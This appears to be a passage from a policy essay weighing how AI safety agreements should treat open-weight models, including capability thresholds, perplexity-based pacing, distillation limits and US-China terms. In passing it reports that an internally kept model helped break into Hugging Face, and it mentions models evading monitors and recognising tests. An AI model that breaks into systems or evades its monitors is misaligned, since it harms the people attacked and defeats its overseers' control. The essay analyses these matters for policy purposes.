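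Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is no different from an openly nationalist race. ("SURA" is the opposing idea, that employees who think their company is reckless should quit and warn the public.) He argues that in both cases a small group decides that it is good and therefore hurries to build dangerous technology before others can. He thinks people should act in ways that would still make the world better if everyone did the same, and that plan C fails this test because every laboratory can consider itself the careful one. He has only medium confidence in his argument. Alexander could reply that careless companies will keep racing whatever the careful ones do.

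In his essay, Buterin also explains why he sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and why he can't take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. But he separately considers how he would pursue safety if he were more worried about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights. His objection to a small coalition therefore doesn't depend on favouring open weights, and it isn't evidence that open-weight models would stop a developer with a decisive lead. Governments could also use treaties to widen the coalition without anyone publishing weights.

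### Who controls the counterweight

Open-weight models depend on a few rich sponsors, and Meta showed how quickly one can change its policy. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said the company must be careful about what it open-sources (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, 2025). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from the open Llama family. Il Foglio reports that Meta gave security as the reason. In August Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

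Meta's old Llama weights still work, and other sponsors have appeared. Nvidia has committed $26 billion to developing its own open models, and it has a lasting reason to publish them because it profits from selling chips. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre also released Apertus, a publicly funded open model, though it was far from the frontier. If the richer sponsors stopped, users would keep the models they had, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month.

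Large models also need scarce chips. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes, so it takes at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold them. Most users would have to rent such machines, often from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. They would then depend on a host instead of a laboratory, which is better because they could move the same model to another host. Many users could also manage with a much smaller model.

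Users who rely on Chinese open models also depend on Beijing to allow their release. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that regulators held up Chinese releases for three to six months in 2023. Developers must still submit extensive tests, mostly on political and social content. Sheehan thinks this system could fairly easily expand to cover hacking. Beijing can't switch off a model that a hospital in Brazil has already downloaded, and the hospital can retrain it to remove any political bias it finds. But Beijing could block the release of the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Foreign users would then lose their best source of open models just when closed models had become most powerful.

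Wider access also helps attackers, as the tests of open models' hacking abilities suggest. Zuckerberg replies that police and armies will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. This is reasonable, but it makes safety depend partly on some institutions staying ahead, which weakens his case against concentrated power. Buterin prefers to limit what a model can do rather than who may use it. In October he praised Moonshot for deliberately leaving advanced offensive hacking out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. With this approach, everybody has the same model and defenders gain time to repair old software, but they also lose a tool for finding its flaws.

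### What an agreement could remove

The fourth premise holds only for some agreements. The White House accord does not restrict open weights, and Amodei wants tests for the most capable models, not a ban. Even if an agreement ended all new open releases, people would keep the models they had already downloaded. Hugging Face could still analyse an attack with GLM-5.2, and a closed laboratory still couldn't charge much for work that GLM-5.2 does well.

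This protection would weaken as closed models improved, because the old open models would be unable to do more of the valuable work. It would weaken more slowly if the signatories actually slowed down. The protection against a decisive lead would hardly change, since open models provide little of it now.

Customers would be worst off if the signatories restricted open-weight rivals and also got legal permission to coordinate their own pace of development. At present, a closed laboratory that raises its prices or delays a better model can lose business to other closed laboratories. If those laboratories coordinated, open-weight developers would be among the few competitors left.

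## What terms should an agreement set for open-weight models?

An agreement should require an open-weight developer to do only what it can do. The table lists the main duties from the White House accord, Amodei's essays and the laws, and shows which ones a developer can still perform after publishing a model's weights.

| Duty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training | Yes | Already done |
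| Admit embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, for the company's next models |
| Wait before using a model to build its successor | Yes | Yes, but other developers needn't wait |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Yes, on altered copies too | Yes, and so can anyone else |
| Guard the weights | Yes | No longer applies |
| Report incidents | Yes | Only those it hears about |
| Monitor use and bar dangerous users | Yes | Only on its own service |
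| Correct a flaw | Yes | Only for users who install the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only from its own pages |

An open-weight developer can assess risks, admit evaluators and wait before building a successor as well as a closed one can, so there is no practical reason to exempt it from these duties. It also has to guard its weights until it publishes them, because a bad test result would come too late if thieves already had the model. Good security takes a lot of work. Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. An agreement could reasonably require less security from a developer that plans to publish in three months, since it has to protect its weights only until then.

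Once developers publish a model's weights, they largely lose the ability to monitor its use, bar users or withdraw it, so their tests have to cover whatever people might do with the weights for years. Developers should test altered copies of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They should also leave a safety margin, because a model that narrowly fails to build a working exploit today may succeed next year with better tools.

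### Five designs

Under identical terms, every developer accepts the same text, so nobody can complain of special treatment. This works well for everything that happens before a model's weights are published, but a duty such as "monitor" is hard to apply afterward. It means little if it covers only the developer's own service, and extending it to every copy would in effect ban publishing weights, even for models too weak to pose much risk.

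An exemption for open models suits universities, small companies and anyone publishing a model well behind the frontier. But it would also exempt Kimi K3, and closed developers could avoid a 90-day wait by publishing a model's weights. Few would do that with a model they hoped to sell, but a company that makes its money from advertising might. The exemption would also have to apply to individual models rather than companies, since Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not Gemini.

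*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asks Amodei to campaign for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold believes this would slow the industry down, presumably because companies would earn less from each model and have less money to develop the next one. However, the law would not cover internal and research models, so a company could keep its best model to itself, where outsiders know least about it. The law would also immediately give everyone access to any dangerous ability in a commercial model.

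A ban on publishing frontier weights makes most sense for abilities with no quick defence, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon. In a voluntary agreement, it would change very little at present, because Nvidia is the only signatory of the accord that publishes its leading language models, and even the best open-weight models trail the frontier. The developers that a ban is meant to stop haven't signed, and the ban would give them a strong reason not to sign.

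Under capability thresholds, duties begin when a model can do something dangerous, whoever built it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for mandatory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For open-weight models, this design adds a second round of tests on altered copies before the weights are published. It works best for a model that is dangerous in only one field, because testers can identify the ability that matters. Its main weakness is that it depends on tests people trust, and a developer can't withdraw published weights if the tests passed a dangerous model by mistake.

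A delayed-publication rule lets a developer publish any model eventually, once defenders have prepared or equal models are available for download. One simple version would forbid publication until six months after a closed model first reached the same level. By Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, would therefore have had to wait until 18 May 2026 instead of publishing on 20 April, a delay of four weeks. A twelve-month rule would have delayed it by about seven months. The six-month rule would delay a typical follower only briefly, but it would delay an open-weight developer that caught up with the leaders for much longer.

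Nobody can say exactly when defenders are ready, though, and in biology preparing could take years. Allowing publication once an equally capable model is available also lets the least careful developer set the date for everyone else, because every signatory may publish as soon as one outsider does.

### The designs tested on five cases

Each case has a real counterpart. Moonshot is an outsider that published near-frontier weights (Kimi K3), and Google is a signatory that publishes weaker models (Gemma). OpenAI kept internal a stronger model that helped break into Hugging Face. The Swiss universities behind Apertus published a model far from the frontier, and ByteDance is a closed outsider. The table shows what each design would require if it were binding on the developer concerned. In the identical terms, "monitor" covers every copy.

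| Design | Outsider publishes near-frontier weights | Signatory publishes a weaker model | Signatory keeps a stronger model internal | University publishes a small model | Closed outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical terms | Can't comply | Can't comply | Full duties | Can't comply | Full duties |
| Exemption for open models | No duties | No duties | Full duties | No duties | Full duties |
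| Ban on open frontier releases | Can't publish | May publish | No duties | May publish | No duties |
| Capability thresholds | Must test altered copies; can't publish if they fail | Few extra tests, or none | Must test before internal use | No duties below the threshold | Must test, with its filters in place |
| Delayed publication | Must wait | May publish if equal models are available | No duties | May publish if equal models are available | No duties |

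The ban and the delay apply only to publishing weights, so neither would have affected the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. With the exemption for open-weight models, an agreement would cover that model but not Kimi K3. Identical terms would treat Gemma and Apertus as severely as Kimi K3, though the risks are very different.

Capability thresholds produce sensible results in all five cases. The university case needs some care, because a small model can still be capable. A university might distil a strong model into a small one, or fine-tune Kimi K3 for a neglected language and publish the result. A short standard test could show whether such a model needs closer examination. A government institute could pay for the test, as CAISI already does when it tests published weights.

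An agreement could add a delay to the threshold design without much trouble. Developers could release a model immediately if it passed the tests by a wide margin, and hold back one near the threshold until companies had repaired the flaws it could exploit.

While the agreement is voluntary, its terms don't bind developers that haven't joined. Moonshot could publish and ByteDance could carry on under any of the five designs, so the choice of design matters for these companies mainly because it affects whether they would be willing to join.

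### Measuring a threshold with computing power

The American laws use 10²⁶ training operations as their main threshold, and Amodei's June proposal also starts with a compute threshold. But in December his company, Anthropic, reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A developer may still have duties under these laws because of another, larger model. Even so, compute thresholds now look much less useful, because one that misses several of the world's strongest closed models will certainly miss some of the open-weight models behind them.

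### Pachocki's proposal

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for laboratories to slow down voluntarily until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). On 22 November, he argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should measure how far they have progressed by comparing their models' perplexity.

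A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next in a text. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln p over all the tokens in the text

perplexity = e raised to the power of the log-perplexity

A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. For a base model, developers also call the log-perplexity the pre-training loss.

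Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. An OpenAI model began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but can't say what they will be.

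He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and don't cross it until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This milestone suits closed models better than open ones, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the monitor. Reaching the milestone might therefore justify training a stronger model but not publishing its weights.

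### Objections to perplexity as a limit

Mint's *Explained* summarises four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Laboratories use different test data, and perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses progress made after pre-training. Some of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much, so the lowest possible perplexity is unknown. As models approach that limit, smaller changes in the score will reflect larger gains in ability.

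One difficulty in comparing laboratories is that their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models have better-looking scores per token because they divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.80 on each, while another splits it into 125 and scores 0.64. Both total 80, so they predict the passage equally well, but only the second would fall below a limit of 0.68. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the passage instead would remove the difference. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also expect that a third party could build a shared test set without much difficulty.

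The gains after pre-training are a more serious problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in it as a limit. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index:

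| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pre-training loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Such a limit would also miss much of what many open-weight developers gain by copying leading models, because they mostly use distilled data late in training.

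Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could worsen its score without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would have to read training code and data to catch subtler ones. They might also need to train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Outsiders could do this further training themselves on a published base model, so an open-weight developer would find it harder to cheat.

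The third is that companies forced to limit pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could produce worse-behaved models, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed practice environments to some recent incidents. Anthropic's automated tests also found less misaligned behaviour in models with more pre-training, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that stronger models are also better at recognising tests, which makes this evidence harder to interpret.

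Larsen and colleagues add that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit. The unused methods might leak to outsiders, or let a company that left the agreement catch up quickly. They still support the proposal because it would gain time and could be amended, but they prefer other ways of pacing. They also note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge compliance. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power, with deployment delays as his second choice.

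thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the score misses at least half the picture, and OpenAI's own numbers support him. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although nearly three years separate them and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Perplexity therefore looks useful as an early warning during training and unsuitable for deciding whether a finished model is safe to publish.

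### Measuring what a model can do

Kaplan would also measure a model's general ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up research. For general ability, he uses a version of Epoch's index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. This helps with open-weight models, which often have fewer published results. But one overall score can hide a dangerous speciality, just as it could hide Kimi K3's weakness at hacking behind its strength at coding.

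Thresholds for publication need direct tests of dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices carry out simulated versions of the key steps with and without a model. The difference in their success shows how much the model helps. Such a trial reflects the real danger much better than a written exam, but it is slow, and developers would need to repeat it for each strong new model. The funder Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role this kind of agreement gives them.

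Lambert objected on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. His objection is strongest against rules that refer to the frontier, such as a ban on "frontier" releases. To enforce that ban, somebody would have to know which model was best, including models that laboratories hadn't released, and people couldn't even agree on how far behind Kimi K3 was.

However, rules don't have to refer to the frontier. Testers can check whether an altered copy of a model can build working attacks on a browser without comparing it to other models. A delay that ends when equal models are available for download requires comparisons only among published models, which anyone can test. The results would still be uncertain, so an agreement would need a margin and an independent body to decide close cases. Lambert himself prefers pacing to a pause despite the measurement problem.

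### Invitations and conditional promises

The simplest way to reach developers outside an agreement is to invite them, and Z.ai has already signed two safety pledges. Invitations can go to open and closed developers in any country, but they won't bring in those who see no danger or no advantage in joining, and the developers who do join may make only weak promises.

Signatories should invite developers that are behind the leaders to join early. A developer six months behind will reach a new capability threshold later than the leaders, so joining would restrict it little at first. If the signatories wait until it has nearly caught up, they will be asking it to stop just when it has a chance to lead. They could also offer benefits in return, such as free testing and early warnings about software flaws.

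A developer that is willing to restrain itself only if its rivals do too can make a promise that takes effect once enough others have made the same one. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled.

In the earlier example of ten developers, where each developer gives up 3.5 by exercising restraint, only four form a stable pact. Suppose the pact takes effect only if all ten join. A developer that refuses then gets 0, because there is no pact, while one that joins gets 6.5, so all ten have a reason to sign.

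But requiring all ten developers to join works only if, when one refused, the other nine would abandon the pact. They would be tempted to go ahead without it, because each would still get 5.5, and the developer that refused would get 9. Requiring all ten also gives a veto to any developer that thinks the danger is imaginary. With a threshold of eight, the pact could go ahead without two such developers, and each member would get 4.5.

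In June, Anthropic set the strictest condition when it pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A more realistic condition would name the developers whose participation matters most, which for a slowdown are the companies with the most chips. ByteDance's participation would matter more than that of a small open-weight laboratory.

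### Chips, copying and hosting

Chip controls don't require an outsider's consent. thezvi names three bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such controls slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights, but they don't affect American outsiders such as Amazon, developers in friendly countries, or weights already online. They also suit a safety agreement rather poorly, because a Chinese laboratory that tested its models thoroughly would get no more chips than one that didn't. Governments could offer easier licences to laboratories that accepted the tests, but that would conflict with America's aim of keeping its lead.

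Limits on distillation more narrowly target followers that copy leading models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports OpenAI's claim that its testers' success rate in extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. However, researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions.

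Such limits also don't affect followers that make progress by other means. They can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't close a copier's account. If a signatory published the weights of a model close to the frontier, outsiders could distil it without limit, while the closed signatories guarded models that were only slightly better.

Duties on hosting services would restore some of the control a developer gives up by publishing a model. A law could require companies that run large open models for customers to use only tested versions, keep records and bar dangerous users. These rules would cover most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3, since few have the machines to run one. They would miss criminals and states with their own chips, hosts in other countries, and small models that run on a laptop. The law should leave organisations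 free to run models for themselves, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July attack. A legislature would have to impose these rules, because competitors who jointly refused to host a rival's models could be sued.

### Antitrust relief in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection for cooperating with rivals on safety, theft and distillation if they release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

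The think tank worries most that developers can't plan around American open-weight releases, which are voluntary and irregular. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 per cent. Among open models with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of the Chinese ones and 29 per cent of the American ones had one of two very permissive licences.

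Under the trade, signatories would publish tested, weaker models much more often, which would give an alternative to users who chose Chinese models for their price or licence. But the trade wouldn't bind Moonshot or ByteDance, so someone looking for a model with weak safeguards could still download a Chinese one. It also wouldn't cover stronger models that signatories kept internal. Protection for joint work on safety and preventing theft might not cover an agreement to slow down.

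The think tank accepts that a suitable model has to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It believes a narrow range of such models exists. To beat the Chinese alternatives, an American release would have to be at least as close to the frontier as the best Chinese open-weight models. The labs would be giving away something nearly as good as the product they were selling, and Chinese competitors could distil it freely.

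Much would depend on what happened when a model failed its evaluation. If the laboratory kept its legal protection after a failure, it would have a reason to submit models that would fail, since it would rather not give its models away. If it lost the protection, the evaluators would come under pressure to pass a dangerous model. The government could avoid both problems by requiring the laboratory to publish its strongest older model that had passed.

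### An agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could reach further than any of these methods because it could cover Moonshot, ByteDance and Amazon. Amodei has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a start, but it doesn't limit either country's models. Even a full agreement would not cover developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, unless their governments joined.

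Terms on publishing weights would be easier to agree on than terms on training. The Chinese government could enforce a delay in publication through its existing approval system. A ban would conflict with its support for open models, but a delay of a few months would preserve most of their benefits to China. China could reasonably insist that Meta and Nvidia delay their releases too.

Both governments could also check compliance much more easily than they could check a limit on self-improvement, because anyone can see when a company puts weights online, download them and test what they can do.
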